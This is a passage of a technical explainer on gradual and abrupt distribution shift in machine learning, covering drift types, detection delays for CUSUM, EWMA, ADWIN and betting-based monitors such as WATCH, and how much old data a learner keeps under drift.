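# Gradual and abrupt distribution shift: how the shape of drift affects monitoring, adaptation and robustness testing

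## What gradual and abrupt shift are

Distribution shift, or drift, is a change over time in the probability distribution of the data a machine-learning model works with. A model learns from past data but is used on later data, which may differ. For example, new kinds of spam appear after a spam filter is trained, and customers' habits change after a shop builds its sales forecasting model. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, traces the term "concept drift" to a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger.

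Two shifts of the same size can happen at very different speeds. If a factory replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, the readings change from one measurement to the next. A sensor that slowly wears out may take a year to shift its readings by the same amount. The speed affects how soon anyone can detect the change and how much of the old data is still worth learning from.

### What can change

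Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the label, the correct answer that the model tries to predict. The joint distribution P_t(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label at time t. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, say that drift occurs between times t and u when

P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y).

Neither a single odd reading nor ordinary random noise meets this definition, because both can come from an unchanged distribution.

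The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be written as P(X) × P(Y | X) or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), where the bar means "given". These factors separate changes in the inputs, in the label frequencies and in the relation between input and label. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, illustrate all three with a model that sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for a reader looking for a flat.

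- The news site appoints a new editor and the writing style changes. The inputs, P(X), have shifted, but articles about dwellings are as relevant as before.
- A crisis brings more articles about dwellings and fewer about holiday homes. The label frequencies, P(Y), have shifted, because a larger share of the articles is now relevant.
- The reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. The same articles keep coming, but dwellings are now irrelevant and holiday homes relevant. The relation P(Y | X) has changed.

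These changes overlap. Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y | X) also changes. The names overlap even more. A change in the inputs is called "covariate shift" or "virtual drift", and a change in the relation between X and Y is called "real drift", but Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings of "virtual drift" alone.

The decision boundary is the line in the space of inputs where the answer switches from one label to another. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, note that a pure input change leaves the correct boundary where it was, while a change in the relation between inputs and labels moves it and makes the old model wrong. A pure input change can still hurt a real model, which may have learned the boundary badly in a region that used to be rare. If the inputs shift toward that region, the model will make more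 mistakes there.

### Four shapes of change

Call the old distribution P_A and the new one P_B. In an abrupt shift the whole change happens at one change point t₀:

P_t = P_A for t < t₀, and P_t = P_B for t ≥ t₀.

Webb and colleagues count a change as abrupt if it lasts no longer than a maximum duration, which has to be chosen for each application. For example, if a model receives its data in daily batches, a change that took twenty minutes overnight is abrupt.

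Gradual drift is any change that spreads over many observations. It comes in two forms. In mixture drift the old and new distributions coexist, and the share s(t) of the new one grows from 0 to 1:

P_t = (1 − s(t)) × P_A + s(t) × P_B.

Webb and colleagues give the example of an engineer who replaces a faulty node in a sensor network and switches back and forth between the two nodes while testing the new one. In incremental drift there is only ever one distribution, and its parameters θ move:

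P_t = P_θ(t), for example with θ(t) = θ₀ + v × (t − t₀), where v is the speed.

The worn sensor belongs here.

Suppose the typical purchase in a shop rises from €50 to €100. Halfway through a mixture drift, half the customers spend about €50 and half about €100. Halfway through an incremental drift, nearly everybody spends about €75. A chart of the average purchase would show €75 in both cases.

Recurring drift is a return to an earlier distribution, so that P_t = P_u for some earlier time u, with a different distribution in between. For example, people use a phone app differently at home and at work, and switch between the two every day. The return may be abrupt or gradual. Žliobaitė holds that drift involves uncertainty about the future, so a perfectly known seasonal cycle does not count as drift. Ice-cream sales do count, because they peak every summer but the timing depends on the weather.

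Researchers use the word "gradual" inconsistently. Žliobaitė complained in 2010 that it was being used for two different types of change, and it still is. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) and *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) reserve it for mixture drift. *When to Retrain* (2026) applies it to "a continuous interpolation from the old to the new concept", which could describe either type, and *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) uses "incremental or gradual" for any longer change. Webb and colleagues define gradual drift as proceeding by small changes and incremental drift as moving steadily toward the new distribution. Mixture drift, which they call "probabilistic", may or may not be either. A finding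 about "gradual drift" is therefore hard to interpret without checking how the experimenters produced the drift.

### Magnitude, width, rate and path length

Labels such as "abrupt" are coarse, and Webb and colleagues proposed numerical measures to accompany them. All but one of these measures use a distance D(t, u) between the distributions at times t and u.

- Magnitude is D(t, u), the distance between the start and the end of the change.
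- Drift width, which they call duration, is u − t.
- Path length is the total distance covered on the way. Cut the period into n short steps, add up the distances across the steps, and let n grow.
- Rate is the distance covered per unit of time at a given moment. The average rate is the path length divided by the width.

Width is most naturally measured in observations rather than days, because detectors and learning algorithms work with observations. A change that takes one day may span a million observations at a payment company and thirty at a rural clinic. In simulated streams, the nominal width may not cover the whole change. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses an S-shaped logistic curve for the share of new data. On that curve, the new distribution supplies 12% of the data half a width before the midpoint and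 88% half a width after it, so about a quarter of the change falls outside the nominal width.

Now take a sensor reading that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let its mean go from 0 to 3. With the gap between the means as the distance, here is the same total change along three paths:

| Path of the mean | Magnitude | Width (observations) | Path length | Average rate per observation |
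|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 0 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | none (a single jump) |
| Climbs steadily from 0 to 3 | 3 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
| Climbs to 2, falls back to 1, climbs to 3 | 3 | 3,000 | 5 | 0.0017 |

These shifts look the same if only the first and last distributions are compared. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, path length is never smaller than magnitude, and the difference between them measures how indirect the change was. Over a full seasonal cycle, the magnitude is zero, but the path length may be large.

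Webb and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, so two studies using different distances can report different path lengths, and different rates, for the same stream. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. By that measure, the start and end of the sensor's change are 0.87 apart. A mixture drift from one to the other has a path length of 0.87, while the steady climb has one of 1.20 because its intermediate distributions lie off the direct line between the two.

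How to respond to a shift also depends on its magnitude. Webb and colleagues suggest that after a small abrupt shift it probably makes sense to keep the old model and refine it, but that after a large one it may be better to discard the model and train a new one.

### Drift and the performance curve

Most organisations track a model's accuracy or error over time rather than the data distributions. The resulting performance curve may not have the same shape as the underlying drift.

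Suppose a model stays fixed while the inputs of one class shift. The inputs follow a normal distribution whose mean starts 2 standard deviations from the decision boundary, on the correct side, and moves toward it at constant speed. The model misclassifies the inputs that fall across the boundary, which are 2.3% of the class at the start. The error is 16% after the mean has moved 1 standard deviation, 50% after 2, and 84% after 3. The bell curve is thin at its tail and thick in the middle, so a move of a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.6 percentage points at the start and 4 points once the mean has reached the boundary. An engineer who had only the error chart would see a slow rise followed by a steep one, and might well look for an event that caused the change, even though there was none.

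Under mixture drift between the same two end points, by contrast, the error at any moment is a weighted average of the error on old data and the error on new data, so it rises linearly with the share of new data.

| Part of the change completed | Error under incremental drift | Error under mixture drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One third | 16% | 30% |
| Two thirds | 50% | 57% |
| All | 84% | 84% |

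The opposite mismatch is also possible, because an abrupt input change does not increase the error if it moves no data across a boundary. If the class instead jumps 3 standard deviations away from the boundary, the inputs change abruptly and by just as much, but the error falls to practically zero.

An accuracy curve can also fall when the model has not become worse at telling the classes apart. Prati and de Faria show that accuracy depends on how common each class is, unless the model is equally good at all of them. For example, a fraud model that catches 60% of frauds and clears 99% of honest payments is 98.6% accurate when 1% of payments are fraudulent and 95.1% accurate when 10% are, even though the model and what frauds look like have stayed the same.

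Plotting can also make an abrupt shift look gradual, because the plotted error rate is an average over a window of recent observations. With a window of 1,000 observations, a jump in the true error rate from 2.3% to 84% appears as a ramp, and the plotted rate is still only 23% 250 observations after the jump.

### Monitoring and adaptation

Monitoring means detecting that the data have changed, and adaptation means changing the model in response. Gama and colleagues describe a cycle of predict, diagnose and update. The model makes a prediction, the true label arrives later and allows the loss to be calculated, and the learning algorithm may then use the example to update the model.

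A detector computes a statistic from a stream of data or errors and raises an alarm when the statistic suggests a change. Many detectors compare the newest data with a reference window of past data, which may stay fixed or move forward. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and its alarm, and it depends heavily on the shape of the change.

Labelled monitoring tracks the model's errors, while unlabelled monitoring tracks its inputs or the distribution of its predictions. Unlabelled monitoring assumes that drift in these indicates "a potential performance degradation", as Cerqueira and colleagues put it. The property reader example shows that this assumption can fail in both directions. When the reader buys a house, the articles stay the same, so an input monitor detects no change even though the model's predictions become badly wrong. The new editor's prose could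 trigger the same monitor without making the predictions any worse.

Triggered adaptation updates a model only after an alarm, while continuous adaptation updates it all the time or on a schedule. Some papers, including *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026), call these "active" and "passive" adaptation. Triggered adaptation depends on its detector, since a missed change leaves the old model in place and a false alarm may discard a sound one. Continuous adaptation doesn't need a detector, but it uses computing time and labels even when the data isn't changing, and someone has to choose how fast the model forgets. The two can be combined. *When to Retrain* treats the time between full retrains as a separate design choice, where the model either stays frozen or receives a small update from every labelled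 observation.

All of this is easiest when labels arrive promptly, but often they don't. Prati and de Faria mention fraud that a bank can confirm only weeks after the payment, and loan defaults that emerge months after the decision. If the delay is unrelated to the case itself, late labels describe the past accurately, and how much harm the delay does depends on the drift. In the earlier example of a class that moves at constant speed, if labels take as long to arrive as the class takes to move 1 standard deviation, the chart shows an error of 2.3% when the true error is 16%, and 16% when it is 50%.

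Some labels never arrive. A lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so the model's own decisions determine which of its errors are discovered, and performance measured only on accepted cases can be biased. Checking a random sample of all cases avoids this bias but yields fewer labels. When there are no new labels at all, a model can still retrain on its own predictions as if they were correct. This method, called self-training, relies on most of those predictions being right. That can remain true when the data shifts in small incremental steps, but it can fail under mixture drift, where the new data is distant from the outset.

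## Detection theory: how long a monitor takes to notice a jump or a slow change

Any monitor of noisy data sometimes raises an alarm when nothing has changed. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it also delays the detection of real changes because the monitor needs more evidence before the alarm goes off. Detection theory gives the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms.

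Statisticians usually state the false-alarm rate as the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm if the distribution never changes. They often measure detection delay using Lorden's criterion, which is the average delay when the moment of the change and the data before it are both as unfavourable as possible.

Suppose a sensor's readings have a mean of 0 and normally distributed noise with σ = 1. The mean then either jumps to 1 or rises by 0.001 with each reading, so that it reaches 1 after 1,000 readings. The readings could also be a model's average loss on each batch of data.

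### Single readings and running sums

A single-point control chart, or Shewhart chart, compares each reading with a fixed limit. A limit set 3.09 standard deviations above the mean detects only increases and gives an average of one false alarm per 1,000 readings. After the mean jumps by 1 standard deviation, each reading has a 1.8% chance of crossing the limit, so the average delay is 55 readings. After a jump of 3 standard deviations, it is about two. The chart is slow to detect small shifts because it uses only the latest reading. Five readings in a row at 2.5 standard deviations above the original mean would be very unlikely if the mean had not changed, but none of them crosses the limit.

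CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence. Each reading contributes its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the reading is under the new distribution than under the old one. For a jump of size δ from a mean of 0, the contribution and the running sum are

z_t = (δ/σ²) × (x_t − δ/2),

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t),

and the alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h. With δ = σ = 1, each reading adds x_t − 0.5. Readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 therefore take the sum to 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would push the sum far below zero, and a later change would have to make up all that ground first.

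A threshold of h guarantees an average of at least e^h observations between false alarms, so h = 6.9 guarantees about 1,000. For a jump of 1, the true average at that threshold is nearer 6,000. If δ is set correctly, no other rule with the same average between false alarms has a smaller worst-case average delay, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes.

The Page-Hinkley test, common in stream learning, is a version of CUSUM that doesn't require knowing the old mean. It replaces that mean with the running average of all readings so far, and δ/2 with a tolerance that the user picks. The drawback is that drifting readings enter the baseline. If the ramp starts after 1,000 stable readings, this hardly matters, because 346 readings into the ramp the sensor's mean is 0.35 and the running average is only 0.04. If the ramp starts at the first reading, the running average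 is always half the current mean, so the comparison includes only half the drift.

### The delay for a jump and for a ramp

Classical theory assumes the data settle into one new distribution after the change. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) allows the distribution to keep changing. In the paper, g(n) is the expected sum of the log-likelihood ratios over the first n observations after the change. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately the n at which g(n) = h.

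Their worked example is an exponential rise, but the same rule covers the sensor. With normal noise, an observation whose mean has moved by μ contributes μ²/(2σ²) on average. After a jump every observation contributes the same amount:

g(n) = nδ²/(2σ²), so the delay is n = 2hσ²/δ².

On a ramp of slope β, the i-th observation has moved by βi, and the contributions grow with the square of i:

g(n) = (β²/(2σ²)) × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ β²n³/(6σ²), so n ≈ (6hσ²/β²)^(1/3).

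With σ = 1 and h = 6.9, the monitor detects the jump after about 14 readings and the ramp after about 346, by which time the mean has moved 0.35.

Halving the size of a jump quadruples the detection delay, but halving the slope of a ramp multiplies the delay by only 1.6. With the slower ramp, the mean has also moved less by the time of the alarm (0.27 instead of 0.35), so the drift does less damage per observation before it is detected.

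Stricter limits on false alarms also cost less on a ramp. Here is the ideal detector next to the single-point chart:

| Detector | Average readings between false alarms | Delay for a jump of 1 | Delay for a ramp of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point chart | 1,000 | 55 | about 380 |
| Ideal log-likelihood detector | at least 1,000 | 14 | 346 |
| Single-point chart | 1,000,000 | about 11,500 | about 1,900 |
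| Ideal log-likelihood detector | at least 1,000,000 | 28 | 436 |

At the looser setting, the single-point chart looks nearly as good as the ideal detector on the ramp, but much of this is chance, since the chart goes off every 1,000 readings even without drift. At the stricter setting, it is much slower than the ideal detector, and it catches the ramp sooner than the jump only because the ramp keeps growing.

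Accelerating drift is even easier to detect. When the mean grows exponentially, as case numbers do early in an epidemic wave, Liang and colleagues find that the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold h. At a growth rate of 10% a day, doubling h adds only about three and a half days. Changes that fade are hard to detect. The theory guarantees detection if the evidence per observation shrinks more slowly than 1/n, but not if it shrinks as 1/n. For the sensor, a displacement that shrinks as 1/√n is exactly at this limit.

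All these delays assume independent, normally distributed readings and a detector set up with the old mean, the noise level and the exact size or slope of the change. In practice, whoever sets up the monitor has to guess these values. If a CUSUM is tuned to a jump of 1, an average reading lowers its running sum until the ramp has raised the mean to 0.5, which takes 500 readings. An alarm before then depends on a run of high readings.

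A detector built for ramps also needs more computation, because a single running sum is not enough. Each possible starting point implies a different expected value for the current reading. Liang and colleagues give an example of exponential growth with readings of 1, 0 and 10. After two readings, the most likely start of the change is the second reading, but after the third it moves back to the first. The detector therefore keeps a window of past readings and recomputes the evidence for every possible start. The window has to be at least about as long as the expected delay, here 346 readings.

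When the slope is unknown, a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart can try many slopes and use the one that fits best. The version for linear drift in *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring* needs no tuning, and when it raises an alarm it also estimates when the drift began and how fast it is. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared five charts on drifting means. The GLR chart for linear trends performed best overall when false alarms were very rare.

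### Exponentially weighted averages

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) lies between the single-point chart and a long average:

Z_t = (1 − λ)Z_{t−1} + λx_t.

Each new reading enters the average with a weight λ between 0 and 1, and that weight is then multiplied by 1 − λ at every later step. Setting λ = 1 gives the single-point chart. A smaller λ averages over more readings, which reduces the noise but makes the average slower to follow a change. In the long run the standard deviation of Z_t is σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), and the alarm goes off when Z_t is more than a chosen multiple of this from the old mean.

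Suppose the limit is three standard deviations. If we ignore the noise and follow only the expected path of the average, the delays are:

| Weight λ | Limit | Jump of 1 | Ramp of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 11 readings | about 700 readings |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 24 readings | about 310 readings |

So the user has to decide in advance whether jumps or drift matter more. Srivastava and Wu's *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift* found that even an optimally designed EWMA detects jumps less efficiently than CUSUM when false alarms are rare. EWMA does better on drift. Besides the GLR chart, Zou and colleagues recommend a generalised EWMA for balanced protection against drifts of different sizes at practical false-alarm rates.

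Many detectors for machine learning apply such charts to a model's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks how many errors the model makes, while the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) tracks the number of predictions between errors. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average gap and divides the sum by the highest value it has reached. It issues a warning when the ratio falls below 0.95 and an alarm below 0.90. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) recommends EDDM for gradual changes at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden ones, but warns that EDDM is sensitive to noise and prone to false alarms. These false alarms probably occur partly because EDDM compares the model with its best recorded performance, so one lucky stretch makes ordinary performance look like a decline.

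### Fixed and moving reference windows

The charts above compare new data with a known or estimated baseline. When nobody can write down the old distribution, a reference window can serve as the baseline. Whether that window is fixed or moving matters a great deal under slow drift.

Suppose a detector compares the average of the latest 100 sensor readings with the average of the 100 before them. On the ramp, the two averages differ by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The standard error of that difference is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14, so the drift is smaller than the noise. Waiting doesn't help, because the reference window moves along with the data. After 10,000 readings the mean has risen by 10, but the two averages still differ by 0.1. With a limit of three standard errors, about one comparison in 90 raises an alarm, against one in 740 with no drift. An operator could easily dismiss these alarms as the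 usual false ones.

A jump of 1, by contrast, produces a difference of seven standard errors once the newer window contains only new data. After another 100 readings, both windows contain only new data and the difference disappears, so a detector that runs too rarely can miss the jump altogether.

Longer windows make the ramp easier to detect. For two adjacent windows of w readings each, the means differ by βw with a standard error of σ√(2/w), so the ratio of difference to error grows as w^1.5. Here it reaches 3 at about 260 readings per window. Leaving a gap between the windows also helps. If the reference window lies 1,000 readings back, the difference is 1.0 and the ramp is as easy to detect as the jump.

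A monitor with a fixed reference detects all the change that has accumulated since the reference was set, including change that does no harm. Suppose the average age of a hospital's patients rises by a few weeks every year, and a model works just as well for slightly older patients. The monitor will still eventually raise an alarm, and larger windows make it do so sooner. With 100,000 readings in each window, the standard error is 0.0045, so even a shift of 0.02 is more than four standard errors.

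The engineer can then reset the reference to recent data. But if they do this after every alarm that seems harmless, the reference moves with the data, and many small changes can add up to a harmful one that nobody approved as a whole.

A fixed reference also adds its own sampling error to every later comparison. If its 100 readings happen to average 0.1 too high, each comparison will be off by 0.1.

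### ADWIN

The best window length depends on how fast the data change, so Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) proposed adjusting the length automatically based on the data in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. Their algorithm, ADWIN, works on values between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error. Each time a value arrives, it performs three steps.

1. Add the new value to the window.
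2. Split the window into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁, and compare their averages. Repeat this for the other possible splits.
3. If the averages differ by at least ε for some split, drop the older values and check again.

The tolerance is

ε = √( ln(4n/α) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here α is the permitted probability of a false alarm at each step. With α = 0.05, the error rates of two halves of 1,000 predictions each must differ by 11 percentage points to signal a change. With 10,000 predictions in each half, the required difference is just under 4 points. While nothing changes, the window keeps growing and smaller differences become detectable. A faster version, ADWIN2, stores summaries of blocks of data and tests only some of the splits.

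Bifet and Gavaldà prove that if the mean has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN cuts the window with probability at most α at each step. They also prove that if the true means of two parts of the window differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − α.

They then work out what happens when a long stable period ends in a slow linear change. After n₁ steps on a ramp of slope β, the newest n₁ values average βn₁/2 above the old level. The tolerance, meanwhile, shrinks roughly as 1/√n₁. The gap overtakes it when n₁ is proportional to

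(ln(1/α)/β²)^(1/3),

the same power of the slope as in the ideal delay. So ADWIN, without being given the slope, is slower than a detector that has it only by a constant factor. That factor may be large in practice, because the tolerance has to hold for any data between 0 and 1 and for every split.

From then on, the window stays at about this length while the ramp continues, because ADWIN keeps dropping the oldest values. One steady drift therefore produces a series of cuts, and an operator who logs each cut as an event could mistake them for a series of small jumps. This window length also gives roughly the best balance between noise and out-of-date data when estimating the current mean.

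### Tests that work by betting

Conformal test martingales test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally probable. Independent observations from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. The test requires neither the model of the noise that the charts need nor the known limits on values that ADWIN needs.

The test gives each observation a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error on it. The conformal p-value is the share of scores so far that are at least as high as the newest one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model starts making unusually large errors, small p-values become too common.

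A hypothetical gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A bet on small values multiplies the fortune by 1 − (p − 0.5), so a p-value of 0.05 turns 1 into 1.45, and one of 0.95 turns it into 0.55. With evenly spread p-values the average factor is exactly 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if nothing has changed, the probability that the fortune ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so a fortune of 100 is strong evidence of a change.

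This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's. A CUSUM with an average of 1,000 observations between false alarms will eventually raise one, while a betting test with c = 100 has a 99% chance of never doing so, however long it runs. But the stronger guarantee makes detection slower. Each bet multiplies the fortune by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 observations, however large the change.

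The betting strategy also matters, because a gambler who loses steadily through a long quiet period has little money left when the change comes. A running sum without a floor has the same problem. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing the money among five strategies, one of which spreads its bets evenly and never loses, so the total can't fall below 0.2.

If the user can accept occasional false alarms, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure detects changes faster but with a weaker guarantee. It acts as if a new gambler had started betting at every past moment, adds up their fortunes, and raises an alarm when the total reaches c. The average time to a false alarm is then at least c observations.

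### WATCH: separating mild shifts from harmful ones

An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm at any sufficiently visible change, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of young adults changes the inputs but makes prediction easier, so the model doesn't need retraining. Two other changes do call for retraining because they may make the model unreliable: an influx of patients much older than those in the training data, and a new strain that is unusually severe in children, which changes the relation between age and risk.

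The WATCH system runs two martingales side by side, one that monitors only the inputs and one that monitors the model's errors. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses its output to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. When it calculates the p-values, it then gives more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. If the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed and the estimate is right, the weighted p-values are evenly spread again and the error martingale stays low. WATCH raises an alarm only if the errors still look unusual after this correction.

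The pair also gives a rough diagnosis. An alarm without any input change suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, while an alarm with an input change suggests that the new inputs are too far from the old data to correct for.

In their main test of harmless shifts, Prinster and colleagues used a US survey of medical spending. After the first 500 of 3,000 test observations, they sampled the data to favor younger and better-educated people. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, although the model's prediction intervals contained the right answer more often than before. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept their coverage at the 90% target and raised no alarm.

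They also brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm when the brightening was mildest and more than half the images were left clean. Both methods raised alarms when the brightening was strongest and 30% of the images were left clean. Over many kinds of mild image corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale.

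For harmful shifts, Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and labels in three datasets and compared WATCH with methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track directly how often the right answer falls outside the prediction interval. These are the average delays in observations:

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Direct tracking, same guarantee | WATCH, 20,000 observations between false alarms | Direct tracking, same rate |
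|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times faster under the strict guarantee. Under the looser one, it is only slightly faster on medical spending and no faster on bike sharing. The ordinary martingale was as fast as WATCH on all three datasets, so the speed comes from betting on ranks, and the weighting only helps to avoid unnecessary alarms.

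The guarantees assume, among other things, that given the set of past observations, the next one does not depend on the order in which they came. Earlier versions of the paper left this condition out. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while revising the paper with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 5, and constructed a counterexample with three observations in which a gambler gains 8.3% on an average bet even though the hypothesis under test is true. Independent observations always meet the condition, but hourly readings from the same patient are not independent, so the promised false-alarm rate may not hold for them.

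A second difficulty is that WATCH freezes its reference set of past cases once it starts correcting for an input shift, so all later p-values share that set's sampling error. Strictly, the guarantee then needs either a fresh reference sample for every observation or a reference set large enough to match the true distribution of scores. The sampling error, which also affects the fixed window, can trigger an alarm when the data have not changed unexpectedly.

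The correction also depends on how well its classifier separates old inputs from new ones. In one simulation a simple linear classifier could not do this, and WATCH raised an alarm at a shift that a neural network could handle. The intervals there had become too wide and the predictions were no less safe, so even a "harmful" shift in the paper's sense need not mean more errors. If the inputs and their relation to the labels change together, both martingales rise, and the rule wrongly attributes the alarm to the inputs alone. The error martingale also needs the true label of every observation, so any wait for labels adds to the delays in the table.

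For slow drift, the largest gap is in the experiments, where every shift begins at a change point. The formal hypothesis also allows for only one old and one new input distribution, with no gradual transition between them. A slow change in the inputs might cause little trouble, because WATCH keeps updating its estimate as data arrive. A slow change in the relation between inputs and labels seems more dangerous. As long as the input martingale raises no alarm, WATCH keeps adding the cases it has tested to its reference set, so drifting cases would gradually make later ones look normal, much as they raise the running average in a Page-Hinkley test.

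## Learning theory: how much old data to keep when labels arrive

A monitor can only report that the data have changed. If labels keep arriving, the model can also learn from them, but its developers must decide how much old data to keep. A longer history averages out more noise, but its oldest examples come from a distribution that may no longer apply.

### The best window for a steady drift

Take the sensor from the previous section again, with a noise level σ of 1 and a mean that rises by β = 0.001 per reading. Suppose we estimate the current mean by averaging the last n readings. These are about n/2 readings old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true mean by βn/2. The noise in the average has a variance of 1/n. The expected squared error is therefore

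β²n²/4 + 1/n.

The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives n³ = 2/β², so the best window is about 126 readings.

| Window (readings) | Staleness, β²n²/4 | Noise, 1/n | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 63 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 126 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 252 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.251 |

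For other noise levels, the best window is (2σ²/β²)^(1/3). If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times longer and the typical error is half as large.

The ideal detector needed 346 readings to detect this ramp. Its delay follows the same cube-root formula, so at that false-alarm setting the delay is 2.7 times as long as the best window, whatever the slope. The learner should therefore start dropping old data well before a monitor can detect a slow drift.

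Late labels make the data staler. If every label arrives 500 readings late, the lag becomes β(n/2 + 500). The best window shrinks to about 44 readings, but the squared error rises to 0.295, about 25 times as large as before, because changing the window can't remove the delay.

The formula also assumes independent noise. Prati and de Faria measured the errors of a fixed classifier on two standard streams. On electricity-market data, a weighted average of the errors had about nine times the variance that independent errors would give, while on airline data the variance was almost no higher. Real drift may account for some of the excess in the electricity data. If all of it came from correlated noise, the best window would be about twice as long as the formula gives.

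### One jump, then calm

Now suppose that the mean jumps once by δ after a long stable period and then stays there. An average dominated by the old readings has a squared error of δ², while an average over only the k readings since the jump has a squared error of 1/k. Discarding the old readings is therefore better once k exceeds 1/δ². That happens almost at once for a jump of 1 but takes 100 readings for a jump of 0.1. This supports Webb and colleagues' suggestion to replace the old model only after a large shift.

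Once the learner has discarded the old data, it should keep every later reading. After 10,000 readings with no further shift, its squared error falls to 0.0001. A learner that still used the 126-reading window would have a squared error of 0.0079, 79 times higher.

### Exponential forgetting and sliding windows

Many learners fade old data out instead of cutting it off, using the EWMA's weight λ for each new observation. Prati and de Faria give the resulting lags. After a jump, the old distribution's share of the average halves every

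ln 2 / ln(1/(1 − λ)) ≈ 0.69/λ observations.

If the distribution instead moves at a steady velocity v, the average settles at a constant distance behind it:

lag = ((1 − λ)/λ) × v.

With λ = 0.01, the half-life is 69 observations, and the lag on the sensor's ramp is 99 × 0.001 = 0.099.

A sliding window of W observations contains no data from the old distribution exactly W steps after an abrupt change, and its lag under steady movement is ((W − 1)/2) × v. A fair comparison with the fading average requires both to have the same variance. With λ = 0.01, the fading average has a variance of λ/(2 − λ) = 1/199, so the matching window holds 199 readings. Both then lag by 99 readings. The lags are equal for every λ when the variances match, so under steady drift it makes no difference which method the learner uses.

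After a jump, the fading average and the window recover differently. Old data make up half of the fading average after 69 readings and half of the window after 100. The window is completely clear of old data after 199 readings, but they still make up 14% of the fading average at that point. Over the whole recovery from a jump of 1, the squared errors caused by old data add up to 49 for the fading average and 66 for the window. The window also has to store its observations, and Prati and de Faria note that it can produce a sudden step when an unusual burst of old data drops out.

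### Classifiers that follow a slow drift

The same balance applies to classifiers. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace the theory through work by Bartlett in 1992 to a result by Long in 1998. Suppose that the distribution moves by at most Δ per observation, in total variation distance. Let ν be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. (For straight lines in a plane, ν is 3.) A classifier trained on the last n examples then has an extra error of order

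√(ν/n) + nΔ.

The best window length n is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3), and no method has a better rate in the worst case. A more flexible family therefore needs a longer window and has a larger error under the same drift Δ. Multiplying the VC dimension ν by eight doubles both the window and the error.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina extended this in 2012 to other kinds of models, and measured drift by the largest change in expected loss for any model in the family. A change in the data that doesn't affect the expected loss of any of these models therefore doesn't count as drift.

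These results require an upper limit on Δ, which is rarely available in practice. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to do without it:

1. Start with only the latest observation, so n = 1.
2. Compute each model's average loss on the latest n observations and on the latest 2n, and find the largest difference between the two for any model.
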